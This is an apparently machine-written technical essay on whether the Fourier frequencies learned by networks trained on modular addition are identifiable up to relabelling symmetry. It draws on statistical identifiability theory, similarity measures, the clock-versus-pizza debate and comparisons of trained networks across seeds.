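Jeong and colleagues also measured how strong the preference is. Each irrep starts with about 13.3% of the squared weight in the embedding. When they raised the losing irrep's starting share to 15%, it won three of ten runs, and at 18% it won all ten. Without this adjustment, its starting share made no difference to the outcome, which isn't surprising because chance moves that share by only about 0.3 percentage points in an embedding with 256 coordinates for each permutation.

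## Identifiability up to symmetry

A relabelling can turn one network's key frequencies into another's without affecting accuracy. For modular addition, however, it is false that the frequencies are identifiable only up to automorphism in the statistical sense of "identifiable", although some similar claims are true.

A statistical model gives a probability distribution for each value of its parameters. It is identifiable if different values always give different distributions, so that unlimited data would single out one value. Many models are identifiable only up to a known set of transformations, which means that any two parameter values with the same distribution differ by one of those transformations. Factor analysis, for example, explains measurements as linear mixtures of independent Gaussian hidden variables. If we rotate the hidden variables and adjust the mixture to match, the measurements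 keep the same distribution, so even unlimited data determine the hidden variables only up to a rotation.

### Hidden numbers

*Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (Xi and Bloem-Reddy, 2023) describes exactly which transformations remain. In its setting, a generative model draws a hidden value z from some distribution and applies a one-to-one map f to produce the observation, possibly with noise. The analyst knows only a class of possible maps, all with the same set of outputs, and a class of possible distributions for z. For any two maps f₁ and f₂ in the class, an observation that comes from z under f₁ comes from f₂⁻¹(f₁(z)) under f₂.

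According to their Theorem 2.2, the data do not rule out a transformation exactly when it has the form f₂⁻¹∘f₁ for two maps in the class and carries one allowed distribution of z to another. These transformations make up the model's indeterminacy set. If the set contains only the identity, the model is strongly identifiable.

Let z be uniformly distributed on the numbers modulo 7, and let the possible maps be

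fₖ(z) = (cos(2πkz/7), sin(2πkz/7)), for k from 1 to 6.

Every fₖ sends the seven numbers to the same seven points on a circle, and the observer sees only the points. If fₖ sends z to the same point that fⱼ sends z′, then jz′ = kz modulo 7, so z′ = j⁻¹kz. The class of maps therefore allows only multiplications by units. All 5,040 permutations of the seven numbers preserve the uniform distribution, so it rules out none of these multiplications. The indeterminacy set consists of the six multiplications x → ux, so an observer who sees each point one time in seven learns nothing about k.

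A small change to the distribution removes the ambiguity. Suppose we know that the hidden number is 1 twice as often as it is any other number. One point on the circle then appears twice as often as any other, so it must represent 1, and the only multiplication that leaves 1 in place is multiplication by 1. Making 0 more common would not help, because every multiplication leaves 0 in place.

Xi and Bloem-Reddy call a task identifiable if all equivalent models give it the same output, so a task can be identifiable even when the hidden numbers are not. If two laboratories fit this model and get different values of k, they will disagree about whether a given point represents 3, but they will agree about whether the number behind one point is the sum of the numbers behind two others, and about the ratio of two non-zero numbers. Relabelling a set of frequencies preserves the same properties.

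### Known mechanisms

Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2021) give the closest formal analogue of a task symmetry in *Properties from Mechanisms*. They study a hidden state z that changes over time by a known rule m, while the observer sees only x = g(z) for an unknown one-to-one map g. In their example, the state holds the positions and velocities of bouncing balls, the rule is Newtonian mechanics, and the observations are images.

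From one step to the next, the observations change by g∘m∘g⁻¹. Another candidate map h fits the data only if

g∘m∘g⁻¹ = h∘m∘h⁻¹.

The transformation a = h⁻¹∘g turns the true hidden state into the candidate's version of it. Composing the condition with h⁻¹ on the left and g on the right gives a∘m = m∘a. The data therefore determine the hidden state up to transformations that commute with the rule. In the ball example, changing units from metres to inches is one such transformation. If several known rules operate at different times, a must commute with all of them.

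When the rule itself is uncertain, there is more ambiguity, because one rule can imitate another if m₂ = a⁻¹∘m₁∘a for some transformation a. Ahuja and colleagues give the example of sums and products, which imitate each other through the exponential function. The transformer that multiplied modulo 113 by adding exponents used a finite version of this correspondence.

For numbers modulo 7, the theory gives these results:

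| What the observer knows | Transformations that remain | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the rule | all permutations | 5,040 |
| Each step adds 1 | x → x + t | 7 |
| Each step adds the same unknown non-zero number | x → ux + t | 42 |
| Some known steps add 1 and others double | the identity | 1 |
| Two hidden numbers are added, with one code for all numbers | x → ux | 6 |

The last row is modular addition with hidden labels. It fits the theory if the state is the pair (x, y), the next state is (x, x + y), and the inputs and the answer all share one code. A transformation a then commutes with the rule exactly when a(x + y) = a(x) + a(y), which is the definition of an automorphism. If the two inputs and the answer each have their own code, the condition becomes the definition of a task symmetry, and 294 triples of relabellings satisfy it.

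### Visible labels

Unlike the hidden-number examples, a network trained to add modulo 7 gives a probability to every named answer, so we can compare two networks on the same question and the same candidate answer.

Suppose two networks each answer the earlier question, 3 + 6, using a single cosine with weight 10, one at frequency 1 and the other at frequency 2. Both give the right answer, 2, a probability of 95.6%. The frequency-1 network gives 2.2% to each of the answers 1 and 3, while the frequency-2 network gives 2.2% to each of 5 and 6. A sample of 100 answers from one of these networks would include at least one wrong answer 99% of the time, and that wrong answer would almost certainly be enough to identify the frequency.

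The same holds for any network that follows the cosine formula. Its logits depend only on d = a + b − c, and the weight of frequency k is

αₖ = (2/p) Σ_d logit(d) cos(2πkd/p).

The probabilities determine the logits up to an additive constant, which cancels in this sum. The probabilities therefore determine every αₖ, and so the set of key frequencies exactly, not just up to automorphism.

The training data still don't select a set of frequencies. The training labels assign the correct answer a probability of 1, which no network with finite weights can match. When the modulus is prime, a network with any non-empty set of frequencies approaches this target as its weights grow. This holds even for sets in different orbits, such as {1, 2} and {1, 3} modulo 11, so the ambiguity extends far beyond symmetry. Requiring a comfortable margin doesn't narrow the choice much either, since McCracken and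 colleagues obtain one from frequencies drawn at random.

So it is worth separating three statements about a pair of networks. The data cannot distinguish them if they give every answer the same probability. The task doesn't distinguish them if both answer every question correctly. The learner doesn't favour either if training is equally likely to produce both. Examples show how far these can come apart:

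| Pair of networks | Same probabilities | Both solve the task | Equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden neurons exchanged | yes | yes | yes |
| Input weights doubled, output weights quartered (squaring neurons) | yes | yes | no, with weight decay |
| {1, 2} and {2, 4} modulo 11 | no | yes | yes |
| {1, 2} and {1, 3} modulo 11 | no | yes | unknown |
| Frequency 1 alone and 3 alone, modulo 15 | no | no | yes, for a single neuron under Theorem 5.1 |

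In the second row, weight decay selects one balance between the two layers, even though that balance can't be determined from the outputs. In the last row, the approximate symmetry of early training makes two frequencies equally likely, although frequency 3 alone leaves three-way ties.

Symmetric training is therefore equally likely to produce a set K and its relabelled version uK. The symmetry is a property of the training objective, not of the map from parameters to probabilities.

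### Equal probabilities and equal representations

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves a theorem that does apply to networks with visible labels. It covers models in which the probability of label y for input x is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where f(x) is the last hidden layer, a list of M numbers, and g(y) holds the output weights for label y. Ordinary classifiers and many language models have this form. If two such models give identical probabilities, their last hidden layers differ only by an invertible linear transformation, and so do their output weights.

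The proof compares labels in pairs. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of y₁ and y₂ is (g(y₁) − g(y₂))·f(x), so this product must be the same in both models. If M pairs have linearly independent difference vectors, they give M linear equations, which are enough to solve for f(x). The assumption that such pairs exist is called the "diversity condition", and it requires at least M + 1 labels.

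In an idealised addition network with m key frequencies, f(a, b) consists of the waves cos(2πk(a+b)/p) and sin(2πk(a+b)/p), so M = 2m. The condition becomes p ≥ 2m + 1, which always holds for an odd p because there are only (p − 1)/2 frequencies. A linear transformation can mix these waves but can't produce a wave of a new frequency. Two idealised networks with the same probabilities therefore have the same key frequencies. What remains free includes the choice of axes for each circle, the same freedom as the change of basis inside an irrep. (For a real hidden layer the condition can fail. The simpler networks of Chughtai and colleagues had 128 hidden neurons but only 113 possible answers.)

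The theorem assumes that two networks output the same probabilities, so it doesn't apply to networks that learn different frequency sets from different seeds. It implies that a network's function determines its frequencies, but not that two training runs learn the same function.

Roeder and colleagues also report strong experimental evidence that separately trained models approach linear equivalence as data, network size and training progress increase. More training doesn't have this effect on the transformers trained on addition modulo 113, which learned nearly disjoint sets of frequencies even though their test losses reached about 10⁻⁷. The data probably explain the difference. Text contains information about the probabilities of many labels because many words can follow a given passage, whereas a sum has only one correct answer.

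### Nearly equal predictions

Two trained networks almost never have exactly equal probabilities, so it matters whether nearly equal ones are enough to make their representations alike. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two models' probabilities doesn't guarantee similar representations. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first model's probabilities to the second's, weighted by the first model's probabilities.

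The proof starts from a model whose output vectors g(y) all have the same length ρ. For each input x, one label's output vector is closest in angle to the hidden representation f(x). A second model permutes the output vectors among the labels and moves each hidden representation so that it stays at the same angle to its correct label's vector. As ρ grows, both models assign probability approaching 1 to the same label for each input, and the KL divergence between them approaches zero. The hidden representations do not change with ρ, and for some permutations no linear transformation maps one model's representations to the other's. Two models can therefore have an arbitrarily small loss without having linearly related representations, provided each input has only one label.

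Networks with different frequencies are an exact instance of this. In an idealised network, all output vectors have the same length, because each one holds the cosine and sine of the same set of frequencies. The hidden vector for a and b points in the same direction as the output vector of the correct answer. The relabelled network has output vectors g′(c) = g(uc), which are the old ones permuted, and it satisfies all the conditions of the theorem. For p = 7, we can calculate how networks with frequency 1 and frequency 2 compare as the weight of the cosine grows:

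| Weight of the cosine | Loss of each network | KL divergence | Distance between logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.37 | 26 |
| 20 | 0.0011 | 0.018 | 53 |
| 40 | 0.0000006 | 0.00002 | 106 |

The correlation between the two hidden representations is zero in every row because waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated. In a simulation they constructed, Nielsen and colleagues likewise found that the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as ρ rose from 3 to 18, while the mean correlation never exceeded 0.001.

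However, any two sets with equally many frequencies and matching weights satisfy the conditions, whether or not a relabelling maps one to the other. The theorem explains why networks with low loss can learn different frequencies, but not why sets related by a relabelling are equally likely.

Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They restricted the last hidden layer to two dimensions so that they could plot the clusters the classes formed. In one run the trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another between automobiles and horses. Similarly, the frequency determines the order of numbers round a circle, so modulo 7 the number 2 has different neighbours at frequencies 1 and 2.

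The match isn't perfect. The two image classifiers had a KL divergence of about 1.1, so their predictions weren't close. Trucks also stayed next to automobiles in every run. Photographs of trucks look like photographs of automobiles, but nothing in the addition table makes 2 more similar to 3 than to 5.

The table for p = 7 also shows that the logits of the two networks move further apart as the loss falls, so the choice of distance matters. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, prove that a small distance between logits does guarantee similar representations. The KL divergence can be small even when the two models' logits differ greatly on wrong answers, if both models give those answers almost no probability. The logit distance counts these differences in full.

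They also prove that if every answer has probability at least τ, the squared logit distance is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. This bound is too loose to be useful in practice for the last row of the table, where it is about 5 × 10³² and the actual squared distance is 11,200.

In their distillation experiments, where a "student" network learns from the outputs of a "teacher", students that matched the teacher's logits kept more of its linear structure than students that minimised the KL divergence. Modular addition would be a clean test case. A student that closely matches the logits of a teacher with frequencies 16, 30 and 56 has to learn those frequencies, while a student trained only on the correct answers should learn its own set.

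Training on targets with some uncertainty could make the frequencies unique even without a teacher. Suppose the target gives the correct answer 99% probability and divides the remaining 1% equally among the wrong answers. A network that matches this target must give all wrong answers the same logit, and a sum of cosines does this only if it contains every frequency with equal weight. Networks trained from different seeds would then have the same frequencies if they matched the target. Matching it requires a last hidden layer with at least p − 1 dimensions, and weight decay could still prevent an exact match.

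### Several explanations of one network

Even a single trained network can have more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on logic gates, keeping the networks small enough to list the possible explanations. In one network for exclusive-or, with two hidden layers of three neurons, they found 85 different circuits (parts of the network) that each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of simpler gates.

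They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that responded to interventions as each algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. The number of matches rose steeply in larger networks.

Méloux and colleagues left relabellings that merely swap the names 0 and 1 out of their counts, so the ambiguity they found doesn't come from this trivial symmetry. Removing a symmetry therefore doesn't always leave a unique explanation.

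Whether key frequencies have the same problem depends on what a circuit must reproduce to count as a good explanation. If it only has to give the same answers as the full network, any non-empty subset of the key frequencies is enough in an idealised network with a prime modulus, because even one cosine is largest at the correct answer. A network with three key frequencies then has seven such circuits, and one with five has 31. If the circuit must reproduce the logits, only the full set is enough. Nanda and colleagues used the stricter kind of test when they removed frequencies one at a time and measured the loss.

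*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) accepts the main result of Méloux and colleagues and reports measurements showing that the differing circuits it finds are not functionally interchangeable. Frequency subsets with the same accuracy but different logits are a simple example of how this can happen.

Even when the set of frequencies is certain, several accounts can explain how the network computes with them. The disputes over clocks and pizzas, and over cosets and matrices on S₅, were of this kind. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes identifiability in interpretability as only a conceptual analogy so far, because researchers have not yet stated their questions as explicit problems of statistical inference. The frequencies of an addition network are an exception, because the unknown is a set of whole numbers and the logits are the data.

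### What a uniqueness theorem would need

Symmetry limits how precisely any theorem can determine which frequencies a network learns. Suppose a theorem's assumptions do not distinguish between tokens, and they imply that the network learns one particular set K of nonzero frequencies. The same assumptions then imply that it learns uK for every unit u, so K and uK must be equal. For a prime modulus, multiplying by a suitable unit turns any nonzero frequency into any other, so K must contain all of them if it is non-empty. If a network learns only a few frequencies, such a theorem can at most determine them up to automorphism.

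*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves the stronger conclusion that wide networks of squaring neurons must use every frequency to reach the largest margin. The proof measures the size of the weights by cubing the length of each neuron's weight vector and summing the results.

The result depends on this measure. The output of a squaring neuron grows with the cube of its weights, so splitting one neuron's output among several neurons leaves the measure unchanged. Each neuron can reach the same best average margin at any frequency, so the network can combine all the frequencies without increasing the measure. Ordinary weight decay adds up squares instead of cubes, so producing the same output with fewer neurons lowers the total, and the proof doesn't apply.

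Even here, only the set is unique, and the theorem describes the best solution, which training may not find. Morwani and colleagues cite a result that connects training to this solution, but it applies only to global minima of the loss as the penalty on the weights approaches zero. In their experiments with this penalty, trained networks did approach the predicted margin and used all the frequencies.

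For small sets, a natural theorem would be that, for a fixed number of frequencies m and a fixed total weight, the sets with the largest margin form a single orbit. The margin is the same throughout an orbit, so the best sets always consist of whole orbits, and the theorem would have to prove that there is only one. For two frequencies with equal weights, this is true modulo 11, where the orbit of {1, 3} has the largest margin, and modulo 13, where the orbit of {1, 5} has a margin of 1.31 and the next best orbit 0.99. A proof can't assume that different orbits always have different margins, because modulo 15 the orbits of {1, 5} and {3, 5} tie exactly at 1 − cos 72°, or about 0.69, although other pairs have larger margins.

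The theorem would also need to assume that training finds the best orbit, which is not true of the published networks. Three of the transformers trained modulo 113 ended with three key frequencies each, and these three sets belong to different orbits. If a single orbit is best, training missed it in at least two of the three networks. A result that covers such networks would have to include how often training reaches each orbit, which depends on the initial weights and the path of training as well as on the margin.

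For non-commutative groups, symmetry sometimes permits a stronger conclusion. Relabelling fixes every irrep of S₅, so a theorem could single out a small set such as {sign, standard} without breaking the symmetry. The existing theorem, by Morwani and colleagues, instead shows that maximum-margin networks on S₅ use every non-trivial irrep, including the six-dimensional one that never appeared in the 50 networks of Chughtai and colleagues. The proof requires at least 1,190 squaring neurons, whereas those 50 networks had 128 ReLU neurons each.

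## When two networks related by relabelling count as the same

Whether a relabelled network is a different solution depends on what the comparison is for. McCracken and colleagues point out that work on universality has often left the word "similar" undefined. For modular addition there are at least four standards, from strict to loose, and they give very different verdicts on the nine transformers that Chughtai and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues trained modulo 113:

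| Two networks count as the same if they have | Differences treated as noise | Distinct solutions among the nine |
|---|---|---|
| the same function, with the same labels | order of neurons, choice of axes, overall scale | 9 |
| the same function after one task symmetry | also the numbering of the tokens | 9 |
| the same frequencies after normalising each one separately | also the ratios between frequencies | 3 |
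| the same abstract algorithm | also the number of frequencies and the way neurons add angles | 1 |

(From the second row on, the counts ignore how strong each frequency is.)

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, use the strictest standard. They call two networks equivalent only if one's outputs are a positive multiple of the other's. They want a similarity measure that doesn't depend on which inputs are sampled, because a network may contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a special input triggers. Their measure computes similarity directly from the weights, for networks that multiply pairs of linear functions instead of applying ReLU.

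They also trained a small network of this kind on modular addition and compared its checkpoints. The frequencies kept changing after test accuracy jumped to 100% and settled only near the end of training. By the strict standard, a single run can therefore pass through several solutions that all add correctly.

Allowing one relabelling of the whole network makes sense when the numbering of the tokens is arbitrary, as it is with one-hot inputs. It doesn't reduce the number of distinct solutions here, because the nine transformers are all in different orbits. The third standard merges most of them, because it compares only their number of key frequencies, which is three, four or five.

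### Normalising each frequency separately

The third standard comes from the re-sorting of inputs that McCracken and colleagues use to compare neurons. For a neuron of frequency f, the step size d is the inverse of f modulo n when f is a unit. Moving from a to a + d then advances the neuron's wave by exactly 1/n of a turn, so in the order 0, d, 2d, 3d and so on it looks like a wave of frequency 1. McCracken and colleagues call this remapping. (Their printed formula multiplies by the inverse of d instead of by d, which would turn frequency f into f², but the intention is clear.)

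When f and n share a factor, remapping first divides both by it. For example, frequency 35 modulo 91 becomes frequency 5 modulo 13, which has step size 8, and remapping then turns it into frequency 1 modulo 13. So when the modulus is composite, remapping also treats some frequencies as the same even though no relabelling can exchange them.

Consider a network with frequencies {1, 3} modulo 11. The step size is 1 for frequency 1 and 4 for frequency 3, since 3 × 4 = 12. The two groups of neurons therefore need different orders:

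- frequency 1: 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10
- frequency 3: 0, 4, 8, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 10, 3, 7

Each order comes from a different automorphism. If we apply the automorphism for frequency 3 to the whole network, frequency 3 becomes 1 and frequency 1 becomes 4. No single multiplication can turn both into 1, because multiplying by a unit always sends different frequencies to different frequencies.

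We could still apply the separate remappings to the weights by reordering the tokens only for the frequency-3 neurons. The new network adds correctly, but all its neurons have frequency 1, and its margin is 0.32 instead of 1.30. Remapping a network with frequencies {1, 2}, whose margin is 0.74, in the same way would produce the same network. Separate remapping therefore discards the ratio between the frequencies and the difference in margin between the original networks.

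McCracken and colleagues have a good reason to discard the frequency, since they are looking for a common algorithm, not identical networks. They compare an abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, which is the same method whether a programmer implements it with a linked list or a queue. After remapping, every first-layer neuron responds to numbers within a few steps of some centre, and these numbers form an approximate coset. Each frequency group narrows the answer to such a set, and adding up the groups leaves one candidate clearly ahead. About log n random frequencies are enough for this, so the particular frequencies are an implementation detail at this level of abstraction.

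The experiments support the description. McCracken and colleagues trained networks of one to four layers with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, then replaced the neurons with fitted waves. For a large share of these combinations, the networks from all ten random seeds kept their full accuracy.

This is a strong case for a common algorithm, but the ratios are part of how that algorithm works. Groups need different step sizes to exclude different wrong answers, because groups with the same step size would all leave the same ones. The ratios also affect which frequencies a network learns together, since networks modulo 91 that had frequency 2 were less likely to have 1 or 4. That result can't be stated once each frequency has been normalised to 1.

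### Clocks and pizzas

The longest dispute about sameness on this task concerns how networks add the angles. In 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that networks trained on the same data can learn different algorithms. They trained transformers modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with constant attention, which simply adds the two embeddings. A "clock" adds the angles of a and b, as described at the start. A "pizza" averages the two points on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find the right line, or slice. The logits for frequency k, with w = 2πk/p, are

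clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor makes a pizza unreliable when a and b lie nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre.

Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to distinguish their main examples, a constant-attention network and an ordinary one. Distance irrelevance is low when the correct logit depends mostly on a − b. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a logit responds to changes in the two embeddings. It was 99% for the constant-attention network and 33% for the ordinary one. When they reduced the constant-attention network to one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits and the clock formula explained 75%.

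*On the geometry and topology of representations* (December 2025) concludes that both kinds of transformer use the same representations. Its central theorem says that if each first-layer neuron of a given frequency has the same phase for both inputs, the values of these neurons before the nonlinearity form a disc, which is the pizza's sum of two points. If the two phases are independent, the values form a torus, which keeps the two angles separate. A clock's circle of summed angles can't occur at this stage.

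The same paper examines 703 trained networks of each architecture. It records which input pair most activates each neuron and compares the resulting distributions using a statistic that is 0 when they are identical. The distributions for the two kinds of transformer differ by about 0.02 to 0.03, while each differs by about 0.2 from the distribution for a network that receives the two embeddings side by side. Even the original "clock" network, downloaded from Zhong and colleagues' code, has a disc in its first layer.

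In *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues add that both kinds of transformer have pizza-like neurons in the first layer and clock-like terms in later layers and the logits. The number of frequencies also grows logarithmically in both kinds, at nearly the same rate.

The evidence for shared first-layer geometry is convincing, but sharing that geometry doesn't make the networks' outputs identical. The 2025 paper also recomputed the two measurements from 2023, which still separate the two kinds of transformer on average, although individual networks overlap. The paper suggests that these measurements mainly detect whether a neuron's two phases are equal. That would explain why the networks modulo 31 in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, which receive two separate one-hot inputs, have a distance irrelevance of about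 0.98 without necessarily containing a clock in their first layer. It seems best to think of a single family of networks whose logits depend on a − b to varying degrees.

By the two strictest standards, a clock and a pizza remain different, because multiplying the numbers by a unit changes the frequency in both formulas but never removes the extra factor. The difference is fairly small, though, and affects the outputs much less than a difference in frequency does. The logits of a clock and a pizza with the same frequency have a correlation of about 0.9, while those of two clocks with different frequencies have a correlation of 0.

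Zhong and colleagues also found a case where the ratio between two frequencies has a function. Each of the three main circles in their pizza network had an "accompanying" circle with twice its frequency. Two numbers nearly opposite each other on the main circle are close together on the accompanying one, so the accompanying circle covers exactly the pairs on which the main circle fails. A factor of four would also bring such numbers together, but a factor of three would not. The accompanying circles contributed little to the final predictions, and Zhong and colleagues conjecture that they form early and that weight decay later weakens them. ReLU's by-products also have twice the original frequency, so it is hard to tell whether the accompanying circles exist because of this function or are just by-products. Normalising each frequency separately would hide the factor of two.

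### Three tests of "same up to relabelling"

Suppose that two networks modulo 11 sample their answers from their probabilities instead of always choosing the highest score. One has frequencies {1, 2} and the other {2, 4}, which are related by doubling, and each cosine has a weight of 3. Both networks are wrong 18% of the time, but the mistakes of the {1, 2} network are off by 1.1 on average and those of the {2, 4} network by 4.9, measured the short way round the circle. A third network, with frequencies {1, 3}, is wrong only 6% of the time.

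So relabelling preserves how often a network makes mistakes but not which mistakes it makes. The {1, 2} and {2, 4} networks are equally good if the numbers are arbitrary names, but if the numbers stand for times of day, most people would prefer an error of one hour to an error of five.

Averaging the weights of two networks is a more demanding test, which researchers use to find out whether two training runs ended in the same low-loss region. *Model Merging* (2026) describes the usual measure, the loss barrier, which is how far the loss along the straight line between the two networks' weights rises above the average of their own losses. Two networks that compute the same function can still have a barrier between them because their neurons are in a different order. According to *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025), Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that low-loss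 paths between trained networks are straight once differences in neuron order are accounted for.

Permuting neurons isn't enough to match a network with a relabelled copy before averaging their weights. For example, two wide networks modulo 7, with squaring neurons and separate weights for the two inputs, can differ only in that one uses frequency 1 and the other frequency 2. Each has a cosine of strength 10 and a loss of 0.045. Averaging halves every weight that carries either frequency, because each network has nothing at the other's frequency. A cosine's strength is a product of three such weights, so each frequency keeps only an eighth of its strength.

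If we pair the neurons at random, the average network has frequencies {1, 2} and still answers every question correctly, but its loss is 0.36. Other pairings only add terms that mix the two frequencies, and these terms can't reduce the loss because it is convex in the logits. To remove the barrier, we must first undo the relabelling by reordering the second network's tokens, and then match the neurons.

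In the third test, the network must also report which of a and b is larger, with the numbers in their usual order from 0 to p − 1. Doubling modulo 7, for example, turns 3 and 4 into 6 and 1, which reverses their order. Only the unit 1 always preserves the order, so each frequency is in its own orbit.

Some frequencies are then more useful than others. If we write a number's size as a sum of waves modulo 113, frequency 1 accounts for 61% of its variance and frequency 56 for less than 0.05%. A network with frequency 1 can therefore estimate size with a simple linear readout, while one with only frequency 56 needs something more complicated. Joint training would probably favour low frequencies, for the same reason that decimal text favours certain periods in language models.

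Not every additional task has this effect. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, retraining addition networks on subtraction took 640 epochs, compared with 1,410 from scratch. Multiplying by a unit u also preserves the subtraction table, so a relabelled network retrained on relabelled data would need exactly as long. Retraining on multiplication took 1,800 epochs, compared with 1,200 from scratch. A relabelled network can behave differently on this task, because teaching it to compute ab is equivalent to teaching the original network to compute u⁻¹ab.

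### Measuring similarity between seeds

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (November 2026) also gives the most direct measurements of similarity between networks trained from different seeds. It reports a similarity of 0.57 between their first-layer activations, measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA), in addition to the logit correlation of 0.446 mentioned earlier.

CKA compares which inputs two networks treat as alike. Let X be a table with a row for each input pair and a column for each neuron of one network, and Y the same for the other network. After subtracting the mean from each column,

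CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. Reordering the neurons or rotating their axes doesn't change it, but reordering the rows of only one table does. CKA therefore corrects for the symmetries of a hidden layer and not for those of the task.

The logits have a correlation of 0.446 between seeds. Functions of a + b − c, the part that follows the cosine formula, account for 57% of the variance in the logits, and the rest has a correlation of 0.235. The cosine part must therefore have a correlation of about 0.6. Random choice of frequencies could produce this if each network spread its strength over about nine of the 15. That is plausible, since the networks needed their ten strongest frequencies for nearly perfect accuracy.

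To correct for relabelling, one would take the best similarity over all units:

S(f, g) = maximum over u of the similarity between f(a, b, c) and g(ua, ub, uc).

For hidden layers, this means matching the row for (a, b) in X with the row for (ua, ub) in Y. If g is a relabelled copy of f, the corrected similarity is 1, even when the two networks share no frequencies under their original labels. For networks that follow the cosine formula with equally strong frequencies, the corrected correlation is k/√(mn), where m and n are the numbers of frequencies in the two networks and k is the largest number that a relabelling can make them share.

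Choosing the best relabelling also makes unrelated networks look more similar, so the corrected figure needs a baseline. For two random sets of nine frequencies out of 15, it would raise the average correlation from 0.6 to nearly 0.8. A larger modulus gives a clearer test. Runs 1 and 4 of the transformers modulo 113 share no frequencies under the usual labels and two of three after the best relabelling, so their correlation would rise from 0 to 0.67, while random triples would average about 0.43 after the best relabelling. One could estimate the baseline for trained networks by randomly shuffling their frequencies, with their strengths attached, and repeating the search.

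Nobody appears to have reported this corrected measure for modular addition. *Grokking Can Be Steered* gives the uncorrected figures. McCracken and colleagues remap frequencies separately, which is a different operation.

In the closest published experiment, *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to compute properties of permutations, such as the number of descents (places where the next entry is smaller). Some properties are related by a known transformation. For example, the recoils of a permutation are the descents of its inverse. For eight such pairs, they compared a network trained on one property with a network trained on the other, giving the second network either the same permutations, correctly transformed ones, or ones transformed in another way.

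The correct transformation produced the highest CKA in all eight pairs, which is good evidence that matching inputs by a symmetry can reveal similarity that ordinary CKA misses. But Meng and colleagues compared networks trained on different tasks and knew the correct transformation in advance. For two networks trained from different seeds on the same addition table, one would have to search for it among the (p − 1)/2 ways to rearrange the frequencies when the modulus p is prime.
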